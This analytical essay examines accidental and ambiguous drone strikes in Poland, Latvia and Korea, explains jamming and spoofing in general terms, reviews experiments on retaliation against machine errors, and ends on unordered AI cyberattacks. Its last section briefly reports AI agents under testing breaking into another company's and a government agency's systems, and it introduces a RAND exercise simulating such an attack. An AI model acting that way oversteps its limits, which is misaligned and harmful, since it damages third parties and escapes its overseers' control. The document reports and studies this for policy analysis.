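The missile that India accidentally launched into Pakistan in 2022 flew alone, which made it easier for Pakistan to wait. On the night of 9 to 10 September 2025, more than 30 Russian drones flew into Poland, and the Polish government concluded that Russia had sent them on purpose. Eight months later, two drones hit an oil depot at Rēzekne in Latvia. Latvians first feared a Russian attack, but the drones were Ukrainian and had been heading for targets in Russia. Long-range drones mostly fly to programmed coordinates, so they are not autonomous weapons in the strict sense. But Russia and Ukraine constantly jam each other's drones, so in either case the other side's jamming may have pushed the drones over the border.

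### Seven hours over Poland

Polish officials first spoke of 19 drones, then of 21. Prosecutors eventually counted more than 30, in 27 places, according to *30 dronów wleciało do Polski we wrześniu 2025 r. Kto kierował nalotem?*, an article in the Polish daily Rzeczpospolita. The first drone crossed the border at about 11:30 p.m. and the last at around 6:30 a.m. Investigators traced the flight paths to mobile launchers in Russia's Bryansk, Kursk and Belgorod regions and in occupied Ukraine. Several drones crossed Belarus. Some flew until they ran out of fuel, and one came down near Mniszków in central Poland, 300 kilometres from the Belarusian border.

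The drones were mostly Gerberas, cheap drones that Russia uses as decoys to overload air defences. According to Polskie Radio's *Polish prosecutors* (2025), none of those that investigators had examined by 11 September carried explosives.

NATO aircraft shot down up to four drones, with Dutch F-35s downing most of them. It was the first time since Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine in 2022 that NATO had shot down Russian aircraft in its own airspace. Poland asked for consultations under Article 4 of the NATO treaty, which any member can request when it thinks its territory or security is under threat. On 12 September NATO began Eastern Sentry, an operation that brought more fighters and air defences to its eastern border.

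The worst damage that night was to a house in the village of Wyryki-Wola. An early report in the regional newspaper Dziennik Wschodni, *Prokuratura bada sprawę dronów znalezionych na Lubelszczyźnie*, blamed an unidentified drone. On 12 September 2025 a senior United Nations official told the Security Council that, according to Poland, the drones had apparently damaged homes there. Press reports citing unnamed sources then blamed a faulty missile from a Polish F-16, while prosecutors and the defence ministry disclosed nothing. In September 2026 prosecutors announced that an F-35 pilot had fired a Sidewinder missile at a drone, and that the missile had hit the roof and exploded. It damaged buildings belonging to three families but hurt nobody. According to Rzeczpospolita's *Rakieta uderzyła w dom na Lubelszczyźnie po ataku rosyjskich dronów*, the prosecutors dropped the case because the military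 had acted within its powers.

A defender's missile had damaged the house, though Poland at first blamed Russia. No commander meant to hit the house, so the strike was a malfunction in the sense used here. Poland had the wreckage, the orders and help from allies, but it still took a year to publish the cause. Two more missiles missed their targets that night and landed on a farm plot and in woodland.

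### Was the incursion deliberate?

Radosław Sikorski, the Polish foreign minister, called the incursion an attack on NATO and the European Union. Poland's delegate told the Security Council that his government knew it was not a mistake. Germany's defence minister, Boris Pistorius, thought somebody had obviously set the drones on that course, and Norway's foreign minister believed Russia was probing NATO. Keir Starmer, then Britain's prime minister, and Mark Rutte, the head of NATO, were more careful and spoke of Russian recklessness, which could mean carelessness.

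Russia called the accusations groundless. Its delegate told the Security Council that the drones Russia had used against Ukraine that night had a range of no more than 700 kilometres and could not have reached Poland. He also pointed out that Poland had found no warheads, and offered talks with the Polish defence ministry.

Pavel Muraveiko, chief of the general staff of Belarus, Russia's ally, said that jamming had sent some drones off course. Belarusian officials blamed Ukrainian countermeasures. Muraveiko said his forces had shot several drones down and warned Poland and Lithuania about others, and Poland acknowledged that the warning had been useful. President Donald Trump told reporters that the incursion could have been a mistake. Tusk, the Polish prime minister, replied publicly that it was not and that Poland knew it.

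The Russian denial fits the evidence worst. Mniszków is more than 750 kilometres in a straight line from the nearest edge of the Bryansk region, so if investigators have the launch areas right, at least one drone flew farther than the Russian delegate said was possible. The denial also left Moscow unable to claim a malfunction without admitting that its drones had entered Poland. Many people in Poland were still unsure who had sent the drones. PISM, the Polish Institute of International Affairs, cites an analysis of social media in which 38 per cent of posts about the incursion, the largest share, called it a Ukrainian provocation.

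The number of drones is the main reason to believe that Russia intended the incursion. Justin Bronk of RUSI, a London defence institute, and the risk analyst Justin Crump told the BBC that the scale made it almost certainly deliberate. Ukraine jams Russian drones every night, so accidental strays should arrive one or two at a time. However, programmed weapons can also fail together, as Scharre warned, for instance if many of them carry the same faulty route or fly through the same false signals. That seems less likely here because the drones came from several launch areas.

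SIM cards found in the wreckage also suggest intent. Euromaidan Press' *SIM cards in downed drones expose Russia’s months-long plan* (2025) reports that Russian forces had been testing modems with Polish and Lithuanian cards since June, and treats this as preparation for strikes. According to RMF24's *Koniec śledztwa ws. rosyjskich dronów. W środku były polskie karty SIM*, investigators found Polish cards in some of the drones but will not say whether they were stolen or bought illegally. A drone with a local card can send data home over the phone network, so whoever fitted the cards may well have expected the drones to fly over Poland. But a Polish card can also roam on Ukrainian networks, which would be a reason to use one in a drone bound for Ukraine.

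Other facts fit both explanations. A lost decoy would fly until it ran out of fuel and do little harm when it fell, but so would a decoy sent to test NATO's reactions without killing anybody. Newswav's *How Ukraine and Russia’s drone war spread into Europe* notes that false navigation signals can affect decoys more than other drones, which supports the Belarusian account. Belarus's warning also supports it, although a government that knew of a planned raid might have sent a warning as cover. But only some of the drones passed over Belarus, so its account leaves most of them unexplained.

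The public evidence suggests that a deliberate incursion is more likely than a mass accident, though some of the drones may have strayed. Prosecutors closed the investigation in October 2026 because they could not identify who had ordered or directed the raid, which is little evidence of whether it was an accident. Fakti.bg's *Poland drops case of drones with Polish SIM cards* reports that most of the file is classified, including the reasons for closing it, so the Polish government may have better evidence than it has made public.

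Poland believed that Russia had attacked it on purpose, but it used force only against the drones. As in other cases, a belief in hostile intent did not lead to retaliation against the weapon's owner. This case is weak evidence, though, because the drones were unarmed and killed nobody, and Russia is a nuclear power.

### The oil depot at Rēzekne

In the spring of 2026 Ukraine was sending long-range drones against Ust-Luga and Primorsk, Russian oil ports on the Gulf of Finland. Some strayed into neighbouring countries, and on 25 March one hit the chimney of the Auvere power plant in Estonia.

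Around 3:30 a.m. on 7 May, people in Rēzekne, about 40 kilometres from the Russian border, began calling emergency services to report a fire at an oil depot. Firefighters found four damaged tanks, all empty, and put out smouldering cladding. According to Jauns.lv's *После ночного инцидента с дронами в Резекне начат уголовный процесс*, the alert to mobile phones in the area went out at 4:43, more than an hour after the first calls.

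The drones had come from Russian airspace. The Media Line's *Drones That Hit Oil Facility in Latvia Likely Misdirected From Ukraine* describes initial concern about a deliberate attack on a NATO member, and a Ukrainian defence site ran the story under the headline *Russian Drone Damages Oil Depot Tanks in Latvia* (Militarnyi, 2026). But the same article reports that Latvia's defence minister, Andris Sprūds, already thought the drones might be Ukrainian and aimed at Russia, though he stressed that this was only a first assumption. In *Unmanned aerial vehicles from russia enter Latvian airspace*, the Latvian Ministry of Defence also declined to confirm the origin before the investigation was complete.

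Latvian police opened a case under the criminal law's section on crimes against the state. At first they thought one drone had hit the depot and were still looking for the other. Experts who examined the site and the debris concluded that both had struck it, according to Press.lv's *Жителей просят не публиковать видео с дронами*. Ukraine's foreign minister, Andrii Sybiha, promised an apology if the drones proved to be Ukrainian, according to Dovhaniuk's *Latvian police confirm two drones crashed into oil depot in Rezekne*. On 10 May he confirmed that they were, but said Russian electronic warfare had deliberately diverted them. *Ukrainian drone strike on empty Baltic fuel depot prompts top-level resignation* (Höller, 2026) calls this the strongest public confirmation yet of a Russian tactic.

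Latvia therefore had a good guess about the origin within hours and the owner's admission within three days, but Estonia never got a firm answer about Auvere from the debris. Daily Baltic's *Probe finds no evidence of deliberate attack in Auvere drone incident* (2026) reports that prosecutors closed that case in October because the explosion had destroyed too much of the drone to show where it came from. They found no reason to think that anyone had deliberately attacked Estonia. When so little wreckage survives, what the owner is willing to admit can matter more than the forensic work.

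### How jamming and spoofing move a drone

A satellite navigation receiver calculates its position from how long signals take to arrive from several satellites. The signals are very weak at the ground, so a nearby transmitter can drown them out, which is called jamming. A jammed drone has to estimate its position from its own movements, as the navigation system on flight 007 did, and the error grows with distance.

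Spoofing replaces the real satellite signals with fake ones, which the receiver accepts and uses to calculate a wrong position. The Latvian public broadcaster LSM, as relayed by the Ukrainian news agency UNIAN, explained how Russia combines jamming and spoofing. Jamming cuts the drone off from the real satellites, and the fake signals then give it a false location. When the autopilot tries to return to its route, it steers the drone away from it.

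Suppose a drone is flying north through Russia, with the Latvian border 60 kilometres to its west. A spoofer sends signals that place it 100 kilometres east of where it is. The autopilot turns west and keeps going until the calculated position is back on the route. By then the drone is 100 kilometres west of its route and 40 kilometres inside Latvia, but its navigation data look normal. Unlike the crew of flight 007, whose instruments could have revealed their mistake, a drone that relies on satellite signals alone has no other way to check its position.

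This kind of spoofing only requires broadcasting a false position, and a state defending an oil port would have good reason to do that regardless of what lay to the west. Bringing a drone down on a chosen town is harder, because the operator would have to know the drone's planned route and track its movements closely. BB.LV's *Experts explained how Russia redirects Ukrainian drones towards the Baltic states* (2026), citing The Telegraph, reports navigation experts' view that Russia may be redirecting the drones. Lithuania's foreign minister, Kęstutis Budrys, went further and said that Russia does so deliberately. Sybiha's statement was valuable as an admission that the drones were Ukrainian, but his government had good reason to blame Russia for the damage they had done. Russian interference is the most plausible cause of the stray flights, but there is much less public evidence that Russia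 wanted the drones to land in Latvia.

### Did software choose the tanks?

Two drones that had gone off course hit the same oil depot, and Latvians asked whether that could be chance. Modris Kairišs, who heads the Latvian armed forces' centre for unmanned systems, offered an explanation on 22 May. In Kyiv Post's *Latvia Suggests AI May Have Redirected Ukrainian Drones* he says that there are "early forms of artificial intelligence in long-range drones", which search for targets programmed into them. The software may have matched the oil tanks at Rēzekne to its target because they looked like tanks in Russia.

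If the drones had the same route and received the same false signals, they would have ended up in the same part of Latvia even without AI. But this would not explain why both flew into storage tanks rather than fields or houses. Target recognition would explain that, and so would precise steering by Russian operators. With only two drones, it could also have been chance.

Ukraine had a motive to install AI navigation software, which IEEE Spectrum's *How Ukraine’s Killer Drones Are Beating Russian Jamming* describes as getting drones to their targets through heavy jamming. But Meduza's *How drones came to decide the war in Ukraine* (2026) reported in July that drones still used only elements of machine vision and that each needed at least one human operator, although a Russian drone did choose its own target in Zaporizhzhia.

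Kairišs's idea remains a hypothesis, and European Pravda's *В Латвии допускают, что "заблудившиеся" украинские дроны влетели в нефтебазу из-за ИИ-составляющей* reported that nobody had officially confirmed it. A later army review did not publicly settle the question. In July, nra.lv's *Dronu incidents Rēzeknē; atklāta jauna informācija, ko nedrīkst publicēt* (2026) reported that the review had found some shortcomings and led to no disciplinary action, and that its report is classified. The review analysed the Latvian armed forces' own documents and procedures, so it may not have covered the drones' software.

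If Kairišs is right, the drones were autonomous weapons when they struck, and their recognition software correctly identified oil tanks. Like the Patriot computer that classified the Tornado as a missile, the software applied criteria that were too broad for the situation, because they could not distinguish a Latvian tank from a Russian one. A rule against attacking anything outside Russia would not have helped, because the drones would have applied it using the same false position.

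Recognition software would also make an accident look more like an attack. A stray drone without it will usually come down somewhere with no value as a target, as the Indian missile did, and the victim can take that as a sign of error. A drone that searches for fuel tanks will hit fuel tanks, which a real attacker would also target. The tanks hit at Rēzekne were empty, a small sign of error, because somebody planning an attack on Latvia's fuel supply would probably have picked full ones.

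### When a third party causes the malfunction

If Sybiha's account is correct, Russia deliberately caused the strike on Rēzekne by making Ukrainian drones malfunction. A victim that traced the wreckage to its maker and asked only whether that government had meant the strike would find no hostile intent and miss the state that caused it. A victim that already distrusted the drones' owner might make the more dangerous mistake of assuming the owner had ordered the strike and hitting back, while the state that had steered the drones stayed out of the fighting.

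Latvia and Ukraine are friendly, so this did not happen. But an interfering state might try it between rivals, because it would not need to fire anything and could say, often truthfully, that it had only protected its own airspace.

Captured weapons are a cruder way to get the same effect. Władysław Kosiniak-Kamysz, the Polish defence minister, warned that Russia holds many captured Ukrainian drones and could fly them into Poland as a provocation, according to Fakti.bg. The wreckage and its serial numbers would then be Ukrainian. The flight path might also be of little use in identifying who launched the drone, because a diverted Ukrainian drone also arrives from Russia.

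Belarus, explaining the incursion into Poland, and Ukraine, explaining Rēzekne, gave the same excuse: a drone heading for a target in the enemy's country was jammed by the enemy and strayed into a third country. Poland rejected the excuse and Latvia accepted it, though the published technical evidence of jamming does not look much stronger in one case than in the other. The reactions differed because the drones' owners behaved differently. Ukraine had an obvious target beyond Latvia, admitted that the drones were its own, and offered to send experts to help protect Latvian airspace, while Russia denied that its drones could have been in Poland. Ukraine also started with Latvia's trust, which a rival would not have.

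This complicates the premise that a rival with good control over its weapons will make fewer unintended strikes, because an owner can test a weapon thoroughly and still lose it to interference that did not exist during the tests. IEEE Spectrum reported that the Estonian company KrattWorks sent reconnaissance drones to Ukraine in 2022 expecting them to stay useful for about six months, but advances in jamming made them obsolete in three. A state that wants its rival's weapons to be predictable also has to consider its own jammers, since the false signals it broadcasts make those weapons less predictable and may bring them down in a third country.

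### Latvia's response

Latvia did not ask for Article 4 consultations after two drones struck a fuel depot. Baiba Braže, the acting foreign minister, said there was no reason to do so over stray Ukrainian drones because the situation was of a different kind. Poland had asked for consultations after a night in which unarmed drones did little harm and an allied missile wrecked a roof. Each government's response reflected its view of who was responsible, and why, more than the damage. But Poland also faced many more drones, and Latvia did not want to give Moscow an argument against Ukraine.

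On the day of the strike, Russia's defence ministry accused Ukraine of using Latvian airspace to attack civilian sites in St Petersburg, as The Moscow Times' *Russian Military Accuses Ukraine of Launching Drone Attacks From Latvian Airspace* (2026) reports. Braže rejected the idea that the Baltic states had given Ukraine permission. If Russian jamming had sent the drones into Latvia, Russia was blaming Latvia for a flight Russia had caused. Whether or not anyone in Moscow believed the accusation, the victim of a stray weapon can be accused of taking part in the attack.

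Latvians were angry at their government for failing to stop the drones. Officials first said that shooting them down would have endangered people on the ground, but Sprūds then said that drones must be shot down. Prime Minister Evika Siliņa said he had lost her trust and the public's, and he resigned on 10 May. According to Meduza's *Ukrainian drones keep straying into Baltic and Finnish airspace* (2026), Siliņa resigned three days later, four months before a parliamentary election. The governing coalition had other troubles, but European Pravda calls the strike the trigger for its collapse. A government can agree with its public that a strike was an error and still suffer politically for it. The pressure in Latvia was for better air defence, but if the drones had belonged to a hostile state, some of it would probably have become a demand for revenge.

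The region became more willing to shoot. On 15 May Helsinki's airport stopped flights for several hours after authorities reported that at least one drone had entered Finnish airspace, but the Finnish armed forces later said that none had. *Russia is redirecting Ukrainian drones into NATO airspace* (United24 Media, 2026), from a Ukrainian outlet, reports that on 8 June a French fighter shot down a drone that had crossed into Latvia from Russia. Being readier to shoot made sense because the next drone might have killed somebody, but the US Navy also became readier to fire after the Stark was hit, and the crew of the Vincennes then shot down an airliner. Stray flights have continued. Костенко (2026), in *У Латвії виявили уламки військового дрона*, reports that wreckage found in northeastern Latvia on 24 October came from a drone that had probably crossed the border six days earlier.

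### An American drone near the Korean border

On 30 July 2026 South Korean soldiers near the border with North Korea detected an unidentified drone. The army raised its alert level and prepared to shoot the drone down. About an hour later it learned that the drone belonged to US Marines training with South Korean marines, according to The Straits Times' *South Korea evacuates border residents after US drone mix-up*. Village leaders in Cheorwon county had received a text telling people to take shelter, but Korea JoongAng Daily's *U.S. military drone mistaken for unidentified aircraft, border evacuation alert triggered* reports that no evacuation took place.

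The drone had not malfunctioned. *Military seeks closer coordination with US forces after drone misidentification* (Bahk, 2026) reports that the American side had texted an officer at the army corps guarding the area the day before. The message mentioned only an altitude that the corps had already approved, but an attached photograph of a document gave the real one, which was higher and needed the air force's permission. The officer assumed the flight was routine and told nobody. *S. Korea-U.S. communication error leads to near-interception of U.S. drone* (Xinhua, 2026) adds that he had replied that there was no restriction. The Americans had not obtained the formal approval either. As with the Norwegian rocket of 1995, the people monitoring the airspace never received the notice that had been given.

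The allies shared an exercise and had each other's phone numbers, but the confusion still lasted an hour. Bloomberg's report in The Straits Times gives one reason the soldiers were nervous. North Korea had flown five drones over the border in 2022, and in June 2026 a Seoul court had convicted former president Yoon Suk Yeol of sending drones over Pyongyang to provoke the North and justify martial law. On that border, even a government-ordered drone flight might be an attempt to make the other side shoot first.

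Much of the criticism afterwards was that the army had acted too slowly. The Herald Business' *Cheorwon drone alert rattles residents* reports a widespread view that soldiers should have shot the drone down at once, since they had every reason to assume it was North Korean. If they had, they would have destroyed an American drone taking part in their own exercise.

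## Experiments on how officials respond to accidents by machines

Poland treated the drones of September 2025 as an attack, while Latvia treated the strike at Rēzekne as an accident. The incidents differed in who owned the drones, how many there were and what damage they did, so comparing them cannot show how much each difference mattered. In an experiment, researchers can randomly assign people to read one of two versions of an invented incident that differ in a single fact. If one group recommends a harsher response, that fact is probably the reason.

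Most of these experiments varied either whether the incident killed a crew or destroyed only a machine, or whether a person or a machine made the mistake. Whether the victim retaliates mistakenly depends above all on whether it believes there was a mistake, and the experiments provide much less evidence about that.

### Errors by machines and errors by people

Horowitz and Lin-Greenberg (2022), in *Algorithms and Influence*, ran two survey experiments on American national security experts. The experts considered an accident in which a rival's weapon killed American troops. They thought the accident more deserving of retaliation if the weapon used AI than if only human operators were involved. Horowitz and Lin-Greenberg conclude that national security practitioners are less forgiving of errors by AI systems than of similar errors by people.

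This is a comparison between two sets of answers, so it does not mean most of the experts wanted to retaliate in either case. Someone can also think an accident deserves retaliation and still advise against it.

The experts knew they were judging an accident. A government that retaliated on that basis would be punishing what it knew was an error, not mistaking an accident for an attack. The finding still matters to the argument about predictable weapons, because if officials would punish a machine's error even when they accept that it was one, a rival gains less by proving it was unintended, and the victim has one more reason to want the rival's weapons to make few errors. However, the experiment did not compare an accident with a deliberate attack, so a state may still be much more likely to use force when it believes an attack was deliberate.

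Horowitz and Lin-Greenberg also found that the experts were less likely to take military action when AI had analysed the intelligence than when people had. A victim that used its own AI to work out who had fired, and why, might therefore hesitate. An official who distrusts machine judgement in matters of life and death could plausibly both doubt his own side's algorithm and resent the rival's.

Just Security's *The Path to War is Paved with Obscure Intentions*, an essay on AI and signalling between states, describes research with the same result, using the accidental shootdown of an aircraft as its example. It adds that retaliation may stem mostly from a desire to "punish the rival for delegating lethal decision-making to a machine". The summary of findings by Horowitz and Lin-Greenberg supports the essay's account that experts are less forgiving of AI, but does not mention a motive for retaliation.

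Officials might give the same answers for other reasons. They might expect a faulty weapon to repeat its error, especially if every weapon of that type shares the flaw, as Scharre warned, and want to destroy the weapons before they fire again. Or they might privately doubt that the incident was an accident, even though the scenario described it as one. The rival could ease the first concern by grounding the weapons and the second by providing evidence. But neither step would help much if officials want to punish the rival for letting a machine choose targets, because the rival did make that decision.

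### Whom people blame

Newer experiments have measured blame rather than support for retaliation. In *The political viability of AI on the battlefield*, Zwald, Kennedy and Ozer (2025) ran three survey experiments on a representative sample of the American public, varying how the work was divided between human and machine. The more autonomous the machine was, the less people blamed the military operator for a mistake that killed civilians. Autonomy made little difference to how reliable people thought the system was. If officials think like the public, any tendency they have to treat AI errors more harshly probably doesn't come from expecting AI to be less reliable.

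A study of civilian teams seems to point the other way. *AI-Induced Human Responsibility (AIHR) in AI-Human teams* (2026) reports that after a morally bad outcome, people held a human more responsible if the human's teammate was an AI than if it was another person. This somewhat surprised the researchers, because earlier work had found that people are quick to blame AI when they can. A second study varied how harmful the errors were and tested whether perceived autonomy explains the effect.

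The two findings can both be right. Somebody who works alongside a machine may look like the only member of the team who could have known better, whereas the operator of a fully autonomous drone may seem to have had little to do with the outcome. But retaliation depends less on blame for the operator or the teammate than on blame for the government that fielded the weapon, which neither finding covers. As machines become more autonomous and their operators are blamed less, people may blame ministers and commanders more, or there may be less blame overall.

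If blame moves up the chain of command, a government will find it harder to close an incident by punishing subordinates. Pakistan was not satisfied when India dismissed three officers over the 2022 missile launch. If the missile had been an autonomous weapon, India would have had fewer people near the launch to blame, and Pakistan's objection would have been stronger.

### When the only loss is a machine

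In October 2015 Turkey shot down a Russian drone that had strayed into its airspace, and Russia publicly ignored the incident. A month later Turkey shot down a crewed Russian jet, and Russia bombed Turkish-backed rebels and supply convoys in Syria. *Wargame of Drones* (Lin-Greenberg 2022) uses these two cases to introduce a set of games that test whether the presence of a crew explains such differences in response.

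Twenty-eight people with military experience played the games in seven teams. Each team played American military planners at a regional air operations centre and had 30 minutes to recommend a response. In the scenario, Katunia, a fictional country, has shot down an unarmed American reconnaissance aircraft over Dakastan, an American ally, and the wreckage has fallen in Katunia. Four teams learned that the aircraft was a Predator drone. The other three learned that it was an MC-12, a small crewed aircraft, and that all four people aboard had died.

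None of the teams that lost a drone recommended military strikes, but all three that lost a crew did. The drone teams proposed diplomatic protests, fighter escorts for later flights or a show of force. One wanted to threaten economic sanctions. Some players joked about the loss, and one team agreed that "We are not going to war over a Predator." The players who lost a crew spoke more angrily. Two of their teams would have sent forces into Katunia to recover the bodies. On the third, a cyber operations officer argued for moving forces into position and waiting, but his teammates overruled him and chose to strike a single missile site.

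Lin-Greenberg does not claim statistical proof from only seven games. But if exactly three teams would have recommended strikes whatever kind of aircraft they had lost, there was only a 1 in 35 chance that exactly those three would get the crewed version, since there are 35 ways to choose three teams from seven. He also surveyed 158 American officers, who chose from five responses ranging from no action to an airstrike on the missile site. On average, they preferred milder responses to the loss of a drone even when the pilot of the crewed aircraft had survived, so death cannot be the only reason for the difference.

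CNAS had found a similar pattern in a 2016 survey that used a simpler scenario about a territorial dispute. According to CNAS's *Drone Proliferation and the Use of Force*, 64 per cent of the Americans who read that the other country had shot down a crewed aircraft approved of shooting down the next military plane it sent, compared with 23 per cent of those who read about a drone. The 259 respondents were volunteers recruited online, so they did not represent the American public, but a separate sample of 656 people with more knowledge of military affairs gave very similar answers.

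In both the survey and the games, the other country shot down the aircraft on purpose, so participants did not have to judge whether it was an accident. Their answers are evidence about how much force a government would use once it had decided that a strike was hostile. If a rival's autonomous weapon malfunctioned and destroyed an uncrewed patrol boat, the victim might mistake this for an attack and still respond mildly because no one was aboard. After Iran shot down an American Global Hawk in 2019, President Trump stressed, "We had nobody in the drone," and said that a crew would have made a big difference.

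A state could therefore reduce the danger from a rival's malfunctions by keeping its own people out of range, even if the rival's weapons become no more predictable. But governments also seem more willing to shoot at drones. In the CNAS survey, 72 per cent of the Americans approved of shooting down another country's drone in disputed territory, against 45 per cent for a crewed aircraft. Lin-Greenberg reports finding the same willingness in another of his games. More drones on a border could mean more incidents, though each would be less likely to lead to fighting. He adds that repeated losses might eventually provoke a harsher response, and sooner if the state has few drones.

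### Machine speed in RAND's game

In 2020, RAND, an American research organisation, published a study of deterrence that included a wargame about autonomous weapons. Yuna Wong, the study's lead author, described the game in RAND's *The Serious Side of Gaming* (2020). In the game, China was the dominant power in its region, the United States, Japan and South Korea were trying to balance against it, and every side had AI and autonomous systems. The designers had wondered whether robots might destroy one another without anybody caring, but the fighting grew until people died, and Wong recalled that the first deaths "really raised the temperature".

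RAND concluded that the speed of the autonomous systems led to inadvertent escalation in the game. According to Wong, the machines escalated in ways that people did not expect and could not manage. If their owners did not intend those moves at all, the stricter term is accidental escalation. When a machine follows settings that a commander chose, the escalation can fall between accidental and inadvertent.

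The players also signaled resolve and commitment through how much autonomy they gave their systems. In a real crisis, this would blur the difference between an accident and an attack. Suppose a government lets its drones fire without permission to look determined, and one of them sinks a ship. The victim would reasonably hold the government responsible for taking that risk, even though it did not choose the target. A claim of malfunction would also be less convincing because the government had just advertised that its drones could fire without permission.

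RAND's game had no second version with slower machines or human operators, so it can't show how much of the escalation came from speed. The scenario was about a struggle for regional power, so players might have ended up fighting anyway. RAND calls the study exploratory. It is useful because it shows a possible sequence of events, in which clashes between machines seem to have low stakes until somebody dies. *Infinite Potential*, by Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, describes other RAND exercises about an AI-driven cyberattack.

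Participants in a later tabletop exercise, held by CNAS and the Hoover Institution, a research centre at Stanford University, considered how to prevent such clashes between American and Chinese uncrewed vehicles. According to Breaking Defense (2024), they concluded that the United States and its allies should adopt safety rules for their own uncrewed craft even if China refused to, or agreed and then broke the rules. They thought this was the best way to reduce the risk of accidents and of escalation driven by algorithms. This is expert opinion rather than a measured effect, but it usefully corrects arguments that put all the responsibility on the rival, because a state can control how its own craft behave.

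### What players knew about the rival's AI

In early 2023, the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, ran games to test whether knowledge of a rival's AI changes how people handle a crisis. The games, described in CSIS's *Algorithmic Stability*, had 29 players, each with at least ten years' experience in national security. They played Green State, which had a treaty obligation to defend a small country, Orange State, against Purple State. Green and Purple both had nuclear weapons.

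The players were randomly divided into two groups. Their briefings were identical, except that only one group's included intelligence on Purple's use of AI. Purple's moves were scripted and became more violent over three rounds. After an initial crisis, Purple fired missiles at two bases in Orange State and killed four Green advisers. In the third round, it launched widespread conventional attacks on both countries and hit Green's early-warning radars and bomber bases.

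In the first round, knowledge of Purple's AI made no statistically significant difference to the strategy players chose or to how coercive it was. Both groups combined diplomacy with other kinds of pressure. Players without that knowledge did use fewer of the mildest signals, 4 versus 10, and more mid-range ones, apparently to test what Purple could do. They also wanted more direct contact with Purple because they thought the situation would be more stable if each side understood the other's AI. In the second and third rounds, the two groups gave similar estimates of the risk of nuclear escalation.

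The clear difference came in the third round, when players who knew the extent of Purple's AI recommended limited strikes designed to leave Purple a way out. Those who did not recommended a harder conventional response and argued that they had to "escalate to de-escalate".

This result is weak evidence that it is safer to understand a rival's AI. CSIS reports at least six comparisons between the groups and found a significant difference in one. Even if knowledge had no effect, six independent tests, each with the usual 5 per cent chance of a false positive, would produce at least one false positive about 26 per cent of the time. Players also discussed the crisis together before choosing, so one persuasive person could have swayed a whole group. CSIS describes the rival's AI in the first group as "known and balanced", and those players may have been calmer because they thought the sides were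 evenly matched, rather than because they understood Purple better.

Even if the effect is real, it appeared only after large-scale fighting had begun. Malfunctions that could start a war would mostly happen earlier, in peacetime or a crisis, when the groups in this game behaved much alike. All of Purple's attacks were also deliberate, so players never faced an error they might have mistaken for an attack.

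### Whether the victim believes it was an error

An experiment on mistaken retaliation would have to make players the victims of a strike whose cause they do not know. Researchers would give some players strong evidence of a malfunction and others weak evidence, and would tell some that the weapon was autonomous and others that a person had fired it. They would record what players believed about the rival's intent before asking what they wanted to do.

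None of these studies tested what officials would conclude if a rival's malfunctioning weapon struck their side. The experts in *Algorithms and Influence* were judging an accident, and the players in Lin-Greenberg's games were responding to a deliberate attack. *Human vs. Machine* (2024) used a game about a malfunction, but its players were on the side that owned the weapon. In the first move, teams of American experts set rules for a new AI-enabled weapon during a crisis with China in 2026. The game randomly varied whether the weapon was accurate and whether its crew was well trained. The teams then learned that the weapon had not performed as intended, and planned a response to a China that wanted either to escalate or to keep things as they were. The game also assigned China's attitude at random, so it could not show how a victim would interpret the strike. It was designed to examine how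 an AI weapon affects escalation, and the paper uses it to compare human players with language models.

The missing experiment matters because a victim might find a machine's error easier or harder to believe than a person's. Iran found it harder in the case of Aegis. If machine errors are easier to believe, they could lead to less retaliation overall even though officials punish them more harshly. The following numbers are invented to show how this could happen.

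| | A person erred | A machine erred |
|---|---|---|
| Chance that the victim believes the strike was deliberate | 50% | 30% |
| Chance of retaliation if the victim believes that | 60% | 60% |
| Chance of retaliation if the victim believes it was an accident | 10% | 20% |
| Overall chance of mistaken retaliation | 30% | 18% |
| Overall chance of any retaliation | 35% | 32% |

The victim in this example is twice as likely to punish an acknowledged accident if a machine caused it. *Algorithms and Influence* suggests a difference in this direction, though not necessarily of this size. But the victim is also more likely to recognise a machine's accident as an accident, and that has a larger effect on the overall chance of retaliation. If the victim instead thought a machine's error deliberate 60 per cent of the time, the overall chance would rise to 44 per cent. The experiments give some evidence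 about how often victims punish acknowledged accidents (the third row of the table), but almost none about how often they mistake accidents for deliberate attacks (the first row).

Lin-Greenberg's games and the CNAS survey are mainly relevant to the second row. They suggest that a victim who believes it has been attacked is much less likely to use force if the craft it lost had nobody aboard.

### What American players cannot show

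In 2016 CNAS also surveyed 263 people in India. They were much more willing than the Americans to escalate after losing a drone, and their willingness did not differ to a statistically significant degree between losing a drone and losing a crewed aircraft. CNAS suggests this may be because Indians are more used to fighting across a disputed border. If that is right, people could show the least restraint after losing a machine in the places where a malfunction is most dangerous. However, the sample was another group of online volunteers, and the 102 people outside the United States in CNAS's expert survey answered much as the Americans did.

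The argument about predictable weapons also has to apply to states whose rival is the United States, but experiments with American officials are a poor guide to what officials in Beijing or Tehran would do after an American weapon misfired. American planners can usually assume that their country would win a limited exchange. Iran could not assume that in 1988, and its fear of an American attack seems to have made it more willing to stop fighting. CSIS would have liked more foreign players in its games, and Lin-Greenberg recommends repeating his outside the United States.

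The participants in these studies also were not the people who would decide how to respond to a real accident. Lin-Greenberg's players were mostly military officers and enlisted personnel, and he notes that elected leaders might care more about public opinion. In the CNAS survey, people who had served in the armed forces were more likely than others to approve of escalation over a lost drone, which suggests that background matters. In a real case, presidents and prime ministers would hear advice from people with military experience and weigh it against an election, an alliance or a trade agreement, as China's leaders presumably did in 1999.

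Lin-Greenberg warns that players may take more risks in a game than they would in a crisis, because nobody dies if they are wrong. But players who read about four dead airmen also face no pressure from the families, and that pressure could make a real government more aggressive than a team of planners. In 2022, Pakistan waited to see what the other side would say, which a team with 30 minutes or a respondent with a short list of options cannot do.

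## Cyberattacks by AI agents that no state ordered

After two drones hit the oil depot at Rēzekne, Latvia could examine the debris and ask Ukraine about them. A cyberattack leaves no debris, and the attacker can route it through computers in other countries, so the victim may not know who was responsible or whether the attack was intentional. AI agents, programs that use a language model to carry out long tasks with little supervision, could carry out an attack that nobody intended. RAND has run exercises on how American officials might handle this uncertainty. In the summer of 2026, agents that the American company OpenAI was testing or evaluating broke into the systems of another company and of an Australian government agency.

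### RAND's simulated attack on Los Angeles

Smith and colleagues ran RAND's "Robot Insurgency" exercise four times over two months, beginning in spring 2025, and published the results that October. Each group of 11 to 14 players had two hours. The players acted as the Principals Committee, the cabinet-level group that advises the American president on national security, and a facilitator acted as the national security adviser. Of the 50 players, 17 were current or former government officials and the rest were analysts from RAND and elsewhere. Only the last group consisted entirely of officials.

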